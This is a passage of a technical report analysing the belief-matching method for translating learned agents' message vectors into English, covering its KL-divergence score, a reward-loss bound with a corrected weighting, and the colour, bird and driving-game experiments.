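After z, there is still a one in four chance that the car is not crossing. "In the middle" rules this out, so its score is infinite, and the method ranks even the uninformative "ok" above it. If the divergence were reversed, "in the middle" would score clearly better than "ok".

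The score penalizes a vague phrase much less than one that excludes states the message leaves open. If a vector picks out one state and a phrase fits two equally likely ones, the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as it was for "many" in the hexagon example. If the phrase fits ten, the penalty is 2.3 nats. The penalty for a completely uninformative phrase equals the information the vector carries, which is 0.549 nats here. Belief matching therefore tends to err towards translations that are too vague. A reader can be fairly confident that the phrase does not exclude anything the agent's message leaves open, but may underestimate how precise the message was.

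The penalty for excluding a state is usually finite, because a fitted network rarely gives a phrase a probability of exactly zero. Its size depends on the probabilities the network assigns to phrases that people never used in that state. If the human model gives "in the middle" a probability of 0.001 outside the junction, the phrase's score is 0.72. If the model gives it one in a million, the score is 2.44. A few hundred recorded games are too few to distinguish these two probabilities, since the phrase may never appear outside the junction in either case.

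The asymmetry also means that the dictionary does not always work in reverse. To translate a human phrase z_h for an agent, Andreas and colleagues search for the vector z_r with the lowest q(z_h, z_r), which is now weighted by the beliefs the phrase produces. For example, "many" is the best available translation of "hexagon", but translating "many" as "hexagon" is infinitely bad because "hexagon" excludes the other shape that "many" covers.

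Andreas, Dragan and Klein call the belief-matching criterion "rkl" in their released code, which in machine learning often stands for reverse KL. But both their paper and Andreas's thesis write the divergence from the original message to its translation, as this report does.

### Whether the method needs parallel data

Andreas and colleagues say that they have no parallel data, but Levy, Paradise and colleagues disagree in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025). They list the 2017 method among studies that "crucially used parallel EC-NL pairs", meaning pairs of an agent's message and a natural-language text, and present their own work as the first attempt to translate without such pairs.

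UniReps' *Neural Babel* trains a translator on true parallel data for neuralese. A speaker network sees five coloured shapes, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sends a vector of 12 numbers from which a listener network works out the selection. The translator was trained on more than 1.3 million of these vectors, each labelled with the rule behind it. On new examples, it reproduced the whole rule 38% of the time, or 43% if a different rule that selects the same objects also counts as correct. The second score depends on the objects a translation picks out rather than its wording, which is close in spirit to belief matching.

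Belief matching doesn't need labels that pair phrases with vectors. Agents and people don't have to visit the same states either, because the fitted models give a probability for any state that the sampler draws. In their follow-up, *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) also matched vectors with utterances by comparing their meanings.

Levy and colleagues have a point, though. They describe the 2017 study as collecting agents' messages and human phrases "within the same games", and anyone with those records can create pairs by running the agent in a state where a person has spoken. Andreas and colleagues did this for their co-occurrence baseline. But such a pair shows only that the two speakers were in the same situation, and they may have said different things, as when the machine said "yes" and the person said "not sure".

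The method of Levy and colleagues requires less information. Their agents played reference games with photographs and sent messages of six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The translator received these messages and a separate collection of English captions for the same kind of photographs, but the messages were not matched to captions or images. It aligned the two languages using their internal patterns, with techniques developed for translating between human languages without parallel text. The translations captured the main objects in a picture but not all the details.

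| Method | What it knows about an agent's message | What it knows about human language |
|---|---|---|
| UniReps | The correct rule for that message | The rule is the translation |
| Belief matching | The states in which agents send it | The states in which people say each phrase |
| Levy and colleagues | Its symbols only | Captions, with no link to messages |

Belief matching therefore doesn't require paired messages, but every message, whether from an agent or a person, must come with a record of the speaker's state. The records must describe states in the same terms, because x in p(z | x) has to be the same variable for agents and people. If the agents drive on a grid and the only human records are radio traffic between taxi drivers in a city, there is no shared state at which to compare the two speakers, and collecting more of these recordings would not help.

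## What the method guarantees about joint performance

The translation score doesn't account for the listener's actions, so a listener whom a phrase leaves with almost the right beliefs may not act almost as well as one who understood the original vector. Andreas and colleagues proved two propositions about this. Proposition 1 bounds the reward that a team can lose through translation, and Proposition 2 describes which phrase the method picks when people follow several different strategies. Both concern idealised games, and Andreas and colleagues offer them as intuition, not as predictions for the driving game. The published proof of Proposition 1 has a gap, which a small change to the score closes.

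### The bound on lost reward

The idealised game lasts one round. The speaker sends one message, the listener takes one action u, and both receive a reward r(x_a, x_b, u) between 0 and 1. A rational listener takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its beliefs:

U(z, x_b) = arg max_u Σ p(x_a | z, x_b) · r(x_a, x_b, u)

The sum runs over speaker states. Andreas and colleagues point out that this is a weak form of rationality. The speaker's code can be arbitrarily clumsy, and the listener only has to respond to it as well as possible.

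Now compare two teams with the same speaker. In one, the listener knows the speaker's language and acts on z. In the other, a translator replaces z with z′, and the listener acts on what z′ means in its own language. According to Proposition 1, if every translation has a score of at most D, then

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without it − √(2D)

The bound on the loss grows in proportion to the range of the rewards. With rewards between −1 and +1, for example, the loss is at most 2√(2D).

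Translation can't improve the result in this game, because a rational listener who knows the original language already takes the best action given z. *Translating Neuralese* says that translated pairs sometimes do better than pairs with a common language. For that to happen, the native listener must sometimes miss that best action, or the comparison must be with two speakers of a less informative language.

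### The proof

The proof measures the difference between two beliefs by their total variation distance, δ, which is the largest difference in probability between them for any one event. It lies between 0 and 1. In the junction example from the previous section, the beliefs after the vector z and after "crossing now" differ most on whether the other car is crossing, so δ = 5/6 − 3/4 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

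If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, replacing one belief with the other changes its expected value by at most δ. The reward is such a quantity. Take a single context x_b, and let β and β′ be the beliefs after z and z′, and u and u′ the actions that a rational listener takes on each belief. The proof then has three steps:

1. The expected reward of u under β is at most its expected reward under β′, plus δ.
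2. Under β′, the listener prefers u′, so u earns no more than u′ does.
3. The expected reward of u′ under β′ is at most its expected reward under β, plus δ.

Together, these give

E_β r(u) ≤ E_β′ r(u) + δ ≤ E_β′ r(u′) + δ ≤ E_β r(u′) + 2δ

The listener who hears the translation therefore loses at most 2δ in this context. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions*, prove the same limit for any system that acts optimally on a wrong prediction. They add that a large distance may cause no loss, because acting on the wrong prediction can still lead to the right action.

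In the junction example, suppose driving on earns 1 if the junction is empty and 0 otherwise, while waiting earns a fixed w. The driver believes the junction is empty with probability 1/4 after receiving the vector, and 1/6 after receiving "crossing now". The phrase changes the driver's decision only if w lies between these two numbers, and the driver then loses 1/4 − w on average, which is at most about 0.083. The general limit of 2δ, here 0.167, is higher because in other games the rewards of both actions depend on the state.

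Pinsker's inequality, KL(β ‖ β′) ≥ 2δ², connects δ with the translation score. In the junction example, the divergence is 0.022 and 2δ² is 0.014. The score is an average over contexts, so the proof also uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average squared distance is at least the square of the average distance. If the average divergence is at most D, the average distance is at most √(D/2). The lost reward is at most twice that, or √(2D).

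### How low the score must be

| Translation score D, in nats | Largest loss that the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

No team can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5 nats. Below that, the square root means that D must be very small to guarantee a small loss. Even for "crossing now", which scored only 0.025 over the two contexts of the junction example, the bound allows a loss of 0.22. In the illustrative scores from the talk by Andreas and colleagues, the winning phrase, "I'm done", scores 0.2, which allows a loss of 0.63. The runner-up, "going north", scores 0.5 and so has no guarantee.

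The bound is also empty for the example Andreas and colleagues used to introduce the problem. Translating "hexagon" as "many" gives D = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so √(2D) ≈ 1.18. A tighter proof would not help, because both levers look equally good after "many". A rational listener may therefore always pull "small" and lose every round in which the shape is the hexagon. Andreas and colleagues conclude from Proposition 1 that belief matching approximately captures the advantages of behaviour matching, but this is true only when the human language has a close equivalent for the agent's message.

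A different inequality would not help much. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that Pinsker's inequality says nothing about δ from 2 nats upwards and recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality there:

δ ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

This always gives a distance below 1, but the proof doubles the distance, and the result is below 1 only when the divergence is under 0.29 nats. No inequality between δ and KL could raise that threshold far above 0.5 nats, because beliefs of 82% and 18% in two states are only 0.53 nats from beliefs of 32% and 68%, yet their distance is 0.5, which doubles to 1.

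The bound is nearly exact for small scores. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that the constant in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible. Suppose that a vector leaves the listener 60% sure of one of two states, its translation leaves the listener undecided, and a correct guess earns 1. If the undecided listener picks the less likely state, it earns 0.4 on average instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.2. The score in this case is 0.0201, which gives a bound of 0.2007 on the loss.

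A team can still do well when a translation has a high score. For example, "few" has an infinite score as a translation of "hexagon", but using it does not hurt the team's performance in the lever game.

### A gap in the weights

The proof in *Translating Neuralese* averages over listener contexts but changes the weights along the way without justification. The score uses p(x_b | z, z′), which depends on both the agent and people. The lines about reward start with p(x_b), the overall frequency of each context, and end with p(x_b | z), its frequency when the agent sends z. Andreas repeats these steps in the thesis.

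The team's reward depends on contexts weighted by p(x_b | z), because the agent decides when to send z and the translator passes on the phrase whether or not a person would have said it in that situation. The score gives little weight to contexts where people would not say the phrase, even though the phrase is most likely to mislead there.

The counterexample below is a new calculation, not a published result, so the full arithmetic is included. A target is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the listener earns 1 for guessing the side correctly. There are two equally common kinds of scene, and both players can see which kind they are in. In both kinds, the agent sends the vector z when the target is on the left and a different vector when it is on the right. People have two words, A and B. In the first kind of scene, they normally say A for left and B for right. In the second,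 they normally say B for left and A for right. In both, they use the other word 1% of the time.

The agent sends z, and the translator passes on A:

| | First kind of scene | Second kind of scene |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "left" after z | 1 | 1 |
| Belief in "left" after A | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| Weight in the score, p(x_b given z and A) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share of the agent's uses of z, p(x_b given z) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
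| Reward if the listener understands z | 1 | 1 |
| Reward if the listener hears A | 1 | 0 |

The score is 0.99 · 0.010 + 0.01 · 4.605 = 0.056 nats. According to Proposition 1, the loss from translation should be at most √(2 · 0.056) = 0.33. But the listener who hears A guesses wrong in every scene of the second kind, so the actual loss is 0.5, and the team does no better than if the listener guessed at random. Word B has the same score and the same loss, with the two kinds of scene exchanged.

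A larger constant in the bound would not solve this. If people use the wrong word only 0.1% of the time, the score falls to 0.008 and the bound to 0.13, but the team still loses half its reward. As the exceptions become rarer, the score approaches zero while the loss stays the same. With these weights, therefore, a small score cannot guarantee a small loss.

Such a pattern could arise in a driving game. Suppose an agent's message always refers to the left side of the map, while people use "left" to mean the driver's left. The two meanings match when the car is driving up the map and are opposite when it is driving down. A listener who knows the other car is driving down will interpret "left" correctly when a human driver says it, but wrongly when it is a translation of the agent's message.

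### Repairing the guarantee

The repair is to weight each context by how often it occurs when the agent sends the vector:

q*(z, z′) = Σ p(x_b | z) · KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) )

The 2δ bound holds in every context, so it also holds for any weighted average over contexts. If the score and the reward are both weighted by p(x_b | z), Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities connect them without a change of weights, and a message with q* ≤ D lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). If every message the agent sends meets this condition, the same bound holds for the whole game. In the counterexample, q* is 0.5 · 0.010 + 0.5 · 4.605 = 2.31 nats. The bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5, so the repaired theorem correctly gives no guarantee in this case.

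In the sampling algorithm, the repair weights each sampled pair by p(z | x_a) instead of p(z | x_a) · p(z′ | x_a). All phrases then share the same weights, so a phrase such as "hello" can no longer get a low score just because people rarely say it. The repair barely changes the scores of phrases with a stable meaning. In the junction example, "crossing now" goes from 0.025 to 0.026, and "ok" stays at 0.535.

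Other work on signalling also averages over messages according to how often the speaker sends them. *Emergent Communication* (2022), which studies neural agents playing Lewis's games, considers a listener whose reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Part of the team's loss comes from ambiguity in the speaker's code, and the rest comes from the gap between the listener's beliefs and those of an ideal Bayesian listener. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) derives the same decomposition for the words that languages use for relatives, and the loss from the gap in beliefs is exactly the average KL divergence from the ideal beliefs to the listener's. With this reward, the repaired score therefore measures the loss from translation, while Proposition 1 only gives an upper limit on it.

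The repair requires an estimate of what a phrase would convey in contexts where people hardly ever say it, and the human model has few or no records to learn this from. The original weights give such contexts little influence. Another solution is a translator with access to the listener's context. In the counterexample, it could translate the message as A in the first kind of scene and B in the second, and the team would lose nothing. The dictionary that Andreas and colleagues build can't do this because it has only one entry per vector.

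### Finding one human strategy among several

Most people may play a game differently from the agent, but Proposition 2 shows that belief matching can still find the right phrases if some people play it the agent's way. Suppose that human players follow several strategies, each with its own vocabulary, and that one strategy has an exact equivalent, with a score of zero, for every vector the agent sends, while the others have none. The method then translates every vector into a phrase from that one strategy.

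The proof is short. A score is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative, and a phrase that scores zero ranks above every phrase with a higher score. How often a strategy is used makes no difference, because Bayes' rule cancels a factor that is the same in every state.

Andreas and colleagues give the example of drivers who report their positions in absolute or relative coordinates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends the message z whenever its car is in the top left quarter of the map. One human driver in fifty says "top left" there, and the others describe their position relative to their goal. These others say "nearly there" nine times in ten when they are close to their goal and one time in ten when they are not. Otherwise they say "far to go". The four quarters are equally likely, and half the cars in each are close to their goals.

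| Phrase | How often people say it where the agent sends z | Translation score |
|---|---|---|
| "nearly there" | 0.49 | 1.90 |
| "far to go" | 0.49 | 1.90 |
| "top left" | 0.02 | 0 |

Co-occurrence translation picks one of the first two phrases, neither of which says anything about the quarter. Belief matching picks "top left".

The vocabularies have to be separate because the human model is trained on everyone's records together. If some drivers said "left" for the left side of the map and others for the driver's left, the belief after "left" would be a blend that matched neither use. The choice of strategy also must not depend on the state. If drivers switched to absolute coordinates mainly when they were close to their goals, "top left" would also be evidence of being close, so it would no longer match z exactly.

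Andreas and colleagues say that the vocabularies can overlap as long as they are separate within each speaker state. The result is then a mixture of strategies, weighted by context. Words A and B in the counterexample fit this description, since each means "left" in one kind of scene and "right" in the other. If people never made exceptions, both words would score zero under the original weights, even though they have opposite meanings in every scene. Under the repaired weights, a score of zero means that the phrase produces the same beliefs as the vector wherever the agent sends that vector, and the team loses nothing.

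In practice, a phrase can also be too rare to be on the phrase list. The driving game's list includes only phrases used at least four times. If one driver in fifty used absolute coordinates, those drivers would have sent about 40 of the game's roughly 2,000 messages. Divided among a dozen phrases, that is three or four uses each, so many of the phrases would be left out. The bird game's list has only the 50 most common two-word phrases.

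Proposition 2 also depends on the match being exact. Suppose that one in five of the agent's uses of z comes from the other three quarters of the map. "Top left" is still the best description, but drivers who say it are practically never anywhere else. If the human model gives them a one-in-a-million chance of being elsewhere, "top left" scores 2.26 and "nearly there" scores 1.18, so the method picks "nearly there", a phrase about the goal, for a message about the map. If the model gives them a one-in-a-thousand chance, "top left" scores 0.88 and the method picks it instead. When the match is approximate, these poorly measured probabilities can therefore determine which strategy the translation follows.

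## The tests with colours and birds

Andreas and colleagues tested belief matching on two reference games as well as the driving game. In each round of a reference game, both players see the same two candidates, which are either patches of colour or photographs of birds. Only the speaker knows which candidate is the target. The speaker sends one message, and the listener picks a candidate. A listener who guesses at random would score 0.50 on average.

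The method is easy to apply to reference games. The listener context x_b is the pair of candidates, and the speaker state x_a is the same pair with one candidate marked as the target. A listener who sees the pair has only two speaker states to consider, so one number determines the belief distribution: the probability that the first candidate is the target. The sampling algorithm compares a state with a single distractor, which was too coarse for the three positions at the junction but covers every possibility in a reference game.

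### Where the human words came from

In the colour game, the agents receive each colour as three coordinates in a standard colour space called LAB. One gives the lightness, and the other two place the colour between green and red and between blue and yellow. The human words come from a survey by the web comic xkcd in which people named colours. The phrase list is all single words that appear at least five times in the survey data.

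In the bird game, the agents receive each photograph as 256 numbers from inside an image-recognition network. The human phrases come from descriptions collected for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (Reed, Akata and colleagues, 2016). Paid online workers wrote ten one-sentence descriptions of each photograph, in a collection covering 200 kinds of bird. They were given three example sentences and a diagram of a bird's parts, and had to write at least ten words about the bird's appearance without naming the species. Andreas and colleagues took the 50 most common two-word phrases from these descriptions. Each time one of the phrases appeared in a description, they counted it as something a human speaker had said about that photograph.

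The "human speaker" in both games is a label supplied by someone who was not playing a reference game and never saw the other candidate. The people in the survey named one colour at a time, and the workers described one bird at a time, with no listener to help. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that it may take several descriptions to identify a species. When they searched their photographs using a single description, 21% of the top 50 results showed the right species, compared with 49% when they used all the descriptions of that species.

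### The model human

To test translations into English, someone has to read each one and pick a candidate. Andreas and colleagues used a program as the reader, which they call a model human, so that other researchers could easily repeat the test. The program treats a message as a bag of words, ignoring their order. A simple regression, fitted to the human training data, scores how well the words match each candidate, and the program picks the one with the higher score. Ignoring word order makes little difference when messages have one or two words.

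Andreas and colleagues report that the model human "matches the judgments of real humans" 83% of the time on colours and 77% of the time on both birds and driving. These rates are identical to its scores when it listens to human messages in the three games. The colour survey and the bird descriptions don't include any choices by human listeners for it to match, so the agreement rates are probably the same measurement as the scores, which is how often the model human picked the candidate that a person had described. That is a reasonable check that it understands human words, but it doesn't show that human listeners would make the same choices.

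For translation into English, the agent sends a vector, the translator replaces it with a phrase, and the model human picks a candidate. In the other direction, the translator replaces a person's word for the target with a vector, and the learned agent picks a candidate. Andreas and colleagues compared belief matching with two baselines. One replaces each message with a random message seen in training, and the other is co-occurrence translation.

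### Results

| Speaker and listener | Translation | Colours | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Human to model human | None | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Agent to model human | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Co-occurrence | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| | Belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Human to agent | Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Co-occurrence | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| | Belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 |

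Belief matching beats co-occurrence translation in all four comparisons. Its largest gain is on the agents' messages about birds. Co-occurrence translations of these messages are little better than guessing, while belief matching comes within 0.02 of the score for human descriptions. (A chart in the talk by Andreas and colleagues repeats the colour game's translation scores for birds, apparently by mistake. The figures above are from the paper.)

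The translations are mostly easy to interpret. For one colour message, the five best-scoring words were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple". For another, they were "olive", "puke", "pea", "grey" and "brown". "Hot" and "pea" are probably halves of names such as "hot pink" and "pea green", which a list of single words can't contain. A third message gave "pinkish", "grey", "dull", "pale" and "light". These words don't share a hue, but they would all suit a washed-out colour, so the message may have been more about the colour's strength than its hue. The top word, "pinkish", would not have shown this by itself.

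In the bird test, the translations of one message were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", and those of another were "small brown", "light brown" and "dark brown". Andreas and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to tell birds apart by coarse attributes like size and colour. This is plausible, but the translations came from a list of 50 common two-word phrases, which leaves little room for finer detail, so they might look much the same even if the agents used subtler features.

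### How a translation can beat the human speakers

The model human does slightly better with translated colour messages (0.86) than with the words people used (0.83). Andreas and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent found a more effective strategy than the people in the dataset, and that translation preserved it.

The agent certainly had an advantage, because it saw both colours and its training rewarded it for telling them apart. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a distractor that differs from the target in one detail forces the speaker to encode that detail. The people in the survey had no such pressure. But the translator may also have improved the messages by choosing better words than people did, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the candidates are a reddish purple and a bluish purple, and the target is the reddish one.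 The agent's vector identifies it with certainty.

| Word | How often people say it of the reddish purple | How often people say it of the bluish purple | Belief that the target is the reddish purple | Divergence from the vector's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "purple" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "pink" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| "blue" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

A person who names the target without seeing the other colour says "purple" six times in ten, and the listener has to guess. The listener is right when the person says "pink" (three times in ten) and wrong when the person says "blue" (one time in ten). Overall, the listener is right 60% of the time. Co-occurrence translation always chooses "purple", the most common word, so the listener is right 50% of the time. Belief matching always chooses "pink" for the reddish colour and "blue" for the bluish one, so the listener is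 always right.

The order is the same as in the real colour game, where co-occurrence translation scored 0.72, people 0.83 and belief matching 0.86. Yet the agent in the example only identifies the target, which it could do by sending the colour's exact coordinates. The translator chooses the most informative word. When a vector makes the listener certain of the target, its divergence from a phrase is −ln p, where p is the probability the phrase gives the target. Minimising the divergence therefore means choosing the phrase that makes the target most probable, which is also the best way to win a reference game.

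The score of 0.86 therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent and how much from the translator. A useful control would be a program that sees the pair and the target, and picks the word from the list that best identifies the target according to the fitted human model. If this program also scored about 0.86, the translation score would show only that the agent's messages identify the target, and nothing more about its strategy. Belief matching brought no improvement in the bird game, where it scored 0.75 and the human descriptions scored 0.77.

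People who can see the alternatives also do better than the survey suggests. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) recorded 948 games in which one person described a colour to another, who had to pick it out of three. The listeners were right 97% of the time when the colours were far apart, 90% when one of the other colours was close to the target, and 83% when all three were close. Overall they were right about 90% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. The two studies selected their colours differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but 0.83 on two colours is probably well below what real players would achieve.

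The players in these games adapted their descriptions to the other colours. They used 1.7 words on average when the colours were far apart and 3.3 when all three were close. Comparatives such as "darker" appeared in 2% of messages when the colours were far apart and in 14% when one other colour was close to the target. People in the survey behind the translations had no reason to make such comparisons. A human model fitted to this game data would have been a fairer match for the agents, and its phrases might have shown whether the agents also make comparisons.

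### Why translation into English gains more

Belief matching scores 0.14 higher than co-occurrence translation on colours and 0.18 higher on birds when translating into English, but only 0.03 and 0.05 higher in the other direction. Andreas and colleagues don't explain this difference, but the co-occurrence scores are almost the same in both directions, which suggests that it comes from belief matching.

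One likely reason is that the human words contain less information. The agents' messages identify the target 100% of the time for colours and 95% for birds, so the translator can lose a lot of information and still do well. If a person says "purple" and both colours are purple, no vector can restore the missing distinction. The model human's scores on the original words, 0.83 and 0.77, roughly show how much those words convey. But the agents score only 0.73 and 0.60 on translations of human words, so the translations must lose further information.

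The direction of the KL divergence may explain part of this loss. After the word "pink" in the example, the listener's belief is 0.75 for the reddish colour and 0.25 for the bluish one. Suppose the available vectors include a sharp one that gives the reddish colour a probability of 0.999 and a neutral one that fits both colours equally well. The divergence from the belief after "pink" is 1.17 nats for the sharp vector, because it nearly rules out a colour that "pink" leaves open, and 0.13 nats for the neutral one. Belief matching therefore picks the neutral vector and the agent has to guess, although with the sharp vector it would have been right three times in four. Translation into English doesn't have this problem, because the agents' vectors are usually more precise than the human words.

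The agents' code may also lack equivalents for colour names. The agents that Lazaridou and colleagues trained on pairs of pictures compared the pictures' low-level features instead of naming what was in them. If the colour agents do something similar, a vector might mean "the lighter one", which is close to English words such as "pale". But "green" describes a colour regardless of what is next to it. To convey "green", the translator would need one vector when the green candidate is the lighter one and another when it is the darker one, but a dictionary with one entry per word can't offer both.

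### How much weight the scores can bear

The gains in translation into English are large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences may be noise. Andreas and colleagues report one score per condition, without error bars or the number of test rounds. A difference between 0.86 and 0.83 amounts to two standard errors only if each score comes from about 1,200 independent rounds, while a difference between 0.86 and 0.72 needs only about 70. The evidence that translation outdoes the human speakers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that belief matching outdoes co-occurrence translation.

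These standard errors would not cover differences between training runs. Levy and colleagues trained agents on reference games with photographs several times, from different random starting points, and found that translation quality on the same test pictures didn't correlate from one run to another. They concluded that each run produces its own code. Their results also varied with the choice of distractors. The translations scored 9.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with human captions when the distractors came from various other categories, and 6.1 when they came from related categories, such as a cow next to a giraffe. Similar variation in the colour and bird games could easily exceed a difference of 0.03.

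Another concern is that the model human learned what words mean from the same human data as the model inside the translator. If these data link "olive" too strongly with a certain brown, the translator will choose "olive" for that brown, and the model human will interpret it correctly, although a real listener might not. Belief matching is more exposed to this problem than co-occurrence translation because it picks the words that are most informative under the fitted model, which can be rare words with few records. The human words in the test don't have this advantage, since people chose them without the model. Part of the lead of 0.86 over 0.83 could come from this shared training.

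Ordinary disagreement between the model human and real listeners would shrink the advantage of belief matching without removing it. If real listeners chose differently from the model human in 17% of colour rounds, regardless of whether the model human was right, the score for belief matching would fall from 0.86 to 0.74, and the score for co-occurrence translation from 0.72 to 0.65. Co-occurrence translation would score higher only if real listeners had particular trouble with the words that belief matching prefers. A few hundred rounds with human listeners would show whether they do, and would be cheap to run because participants only have to read a word and choose between two colours.

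No independent group appears to have published a replication. The code that Andreas and colleagues released makes one possible for colours, since the survey data are public and the code comes with instructions for downloading them. The bird descriptions are not included. According to a note with the code, Andreas was still trying to find out where the file of bird annotations had come from and whether it was public, and anyone who wants to run the bird experiments can write to him. Later projects have built on the general idea without repeating these tests. *Neural Babel*, for instance, generated new data and trained a translator on labelled vectors, so its results neither support nor undermine the scores for belief matching.

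## The driving game

In the colour and bird games, a listener who works out the speaker's state also wins the round, so one score measures both belief and behaviour. In the driving game the two can differ, because a driver can know exactly where the other car is and still make a bad move, or guess wrongly and get through safely. It is therefore the only one of the three games in which Andreas and colleagues could test separately whether translated messages help a team act.

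### Two cars in the fog

The game takes place on an 8-by-8 grid with one of five road layouts. Each car has a random starting position and goal, and both have to arrive without colliding. At each step, a driver can move forward, move back, turn left, turn right or wait. Neither driver sees the other car. When agents drive, each sends a vector at every step, and the other receives it one step later.

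The human drivers were pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read that they were "driving in a thick fog" with another car on the road and should talk to the other driver so that both would arrive safely. They earned $0.25 per game. Each player had to send at least one message, and each message could have one to three words. The 382 games produced more than 2,000 messages, or about five per game. Andreas and colleagues used 282 games for training and kept 100 for testing.

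A person speaks two or three times in a game, while an agent sends a vector of 64 numbers at every step, even when it is far from the other car. Belief matching has to find a phrase for each of these vectors, including those sent when a person would have said nothing.

The human data is also sparse. The model of human speech learns from about 1,500 messages, but its inputs (a car's position, heading, goal and road layout) can combine in up to 81,920 ways. For nearly every combination, it has to extrapolate from what people said in similar situations.

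### Guessing the speaker's state

In the belief test, a listener receives one message and two possible states, and guesses which state the speaker was in. A model human, built as for the reference games, guesses from English phrases, while the learned agent model guesses from vectors.

| Speaker and listener | Translation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | None | 0.85 |
| Human to model human | None | 0.77 |
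| Agent to model human | Random | 0.50 |
| | Co-occurrence | 0.45 |
| | Belief matching | 0.57 |
| Human to agent | Random | 0.50 |
| | Co-occurrence | 0.45 |
| | Belief matching | 0.61 |

Belief matching is the only method that does better than chance, and only slightly. Andreas and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of identifying a driving state from a message alone, and point out that pairs with a common language also score lower here. The agents do score lower than they did on colours (1.00) and birds (0.95). The drop is smaller for human phrases, from which the model human identified the right driving state 77% of the time, compared with 83% for colours and 77% for birds.

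Belief matching preserved almost all of this information in the bird game, with a score of 0.75, but scored only 0.57 in the driving game. Driving states can evidently be distinguished using human phrases, and even better using the agents' vectors, yet translating between the two loses most of the information. The most likely explanation is that people and agents convey different things about the same situation, or that 1,500 messages are too few to learn when people use each phrase.

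Co-occurrence translation scored below chance in both directions. This could be noise, but a translator can also be systematically wrong. In an invented example, agents send a certain vector only when they are crossing the junction. People who are crossing say "ok" 50% of the time and "crossing now" 30% of the time. People who are approaching say "ok" 60% of the time and almost never say "crossing now". Co-occurrence translation picks "ok", the most common phrase among people who are crossing. A listener choosing between the two states then picks "approaching", because people say "ok" slightly more often in that state, and is wrong every time. Belief matching picks "crossing now", which leads the listener to the right state.

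### Three translated messages

Andreas gives the three best-scoring phrases for messages that an agent sent in three different driving states:

| Rank | First message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | "at goal" | "going in intersection" | "you first" |
| Second | "done" | "proceed" | "following" |
| Third | "left to top" | "going" | "going down" |

The top phrases give information a driver would want. "At goal" and "done" both mean that the first car has arrived. "Left to top" seems to describe a route, which is odd for a car that has finished, and it may rank this high because there are few records. "You first" and "following" both suit a car that is letting the other go ahead, while "going down" only gives a direction.

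The second message has the most consistent translations, since all three phrases suit a car that is entering the junction. But a driver who reads "proceed" alone could take it as an instruction, enter the junction at the same moment and crash. Belief matching doesn't account for this risk, because it treats every phrase only as evidence of the speaker's state.

These phrases also come from drivers with different strategies. Some describe a route, some announce what they are doing, and some negotiate who goes first. Proposition 2 covers such mixtures only if one strategy matches the agent's exactly and has its own vocabulary, and neither condition seems to hold here. Drivers using almost any of these strategies could say "going", so it produces a belief that blends them, and the phrases for a single vector mix directions with negotiation.

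*Translating Neuralese* set out to tell whether the agents send announcements or coordinates, and the sample translations look more like announcements. However, the translator can only return phrases that people used, and people were limited to three words. A slide in the talk by Andreas and colleagues illustrates the problem by showing an agent's message about moving from square (0,3) to square (1,4) next to a person's "In the intersection". Even if an agent sent exact coordinates, "going in intersection" could still be the closest phrase available, so the translation would look the same.

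The translation scores could help distinguish these cases. A vector that gives exact coordinates contains far more information than "going in intersection", so even the best phrase would have a high score. If the vector only indicated that the car was entering the junction, the score could be close to zero. Andreas and colleagues list the phrases for the driving messages without their scores.

### Driving with a recording

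The behaviour test measures how well an agent drives with a human partner. Andreas and colleagues found that replaying their game records was the most reliable way to get the most out of them. The program repeats one human player's moves and messages exactly as recorded in a complete game. An agent drives the other car and receives the messages translated into vectors. The recorded driver doesn't respond to anything the agent sends, and a draft of the paper in the talk's slides calls this partner a "deaf" model human.

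Suppose the recorded driver said "going" in the original game and entered the junction while the other person waited. In the replay, the agent has to understand the translation of "going" and wait too. If it enters instead and announces this in its own code, the recorded driver still drives on. In another game, the recorded driver may have stopped because the original partner asked to go first. The replayed car then stops at the same step, even if the agent is far away and has asked for nothing.

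| Drivers | Translation | Reward | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | None | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Two people | None | — | 0.77 |
| Recorded person and agent | Random | 1.35 | 0.64 |
| | Co-occurrence | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| | Belief matching | 1.54 | 0.67 |

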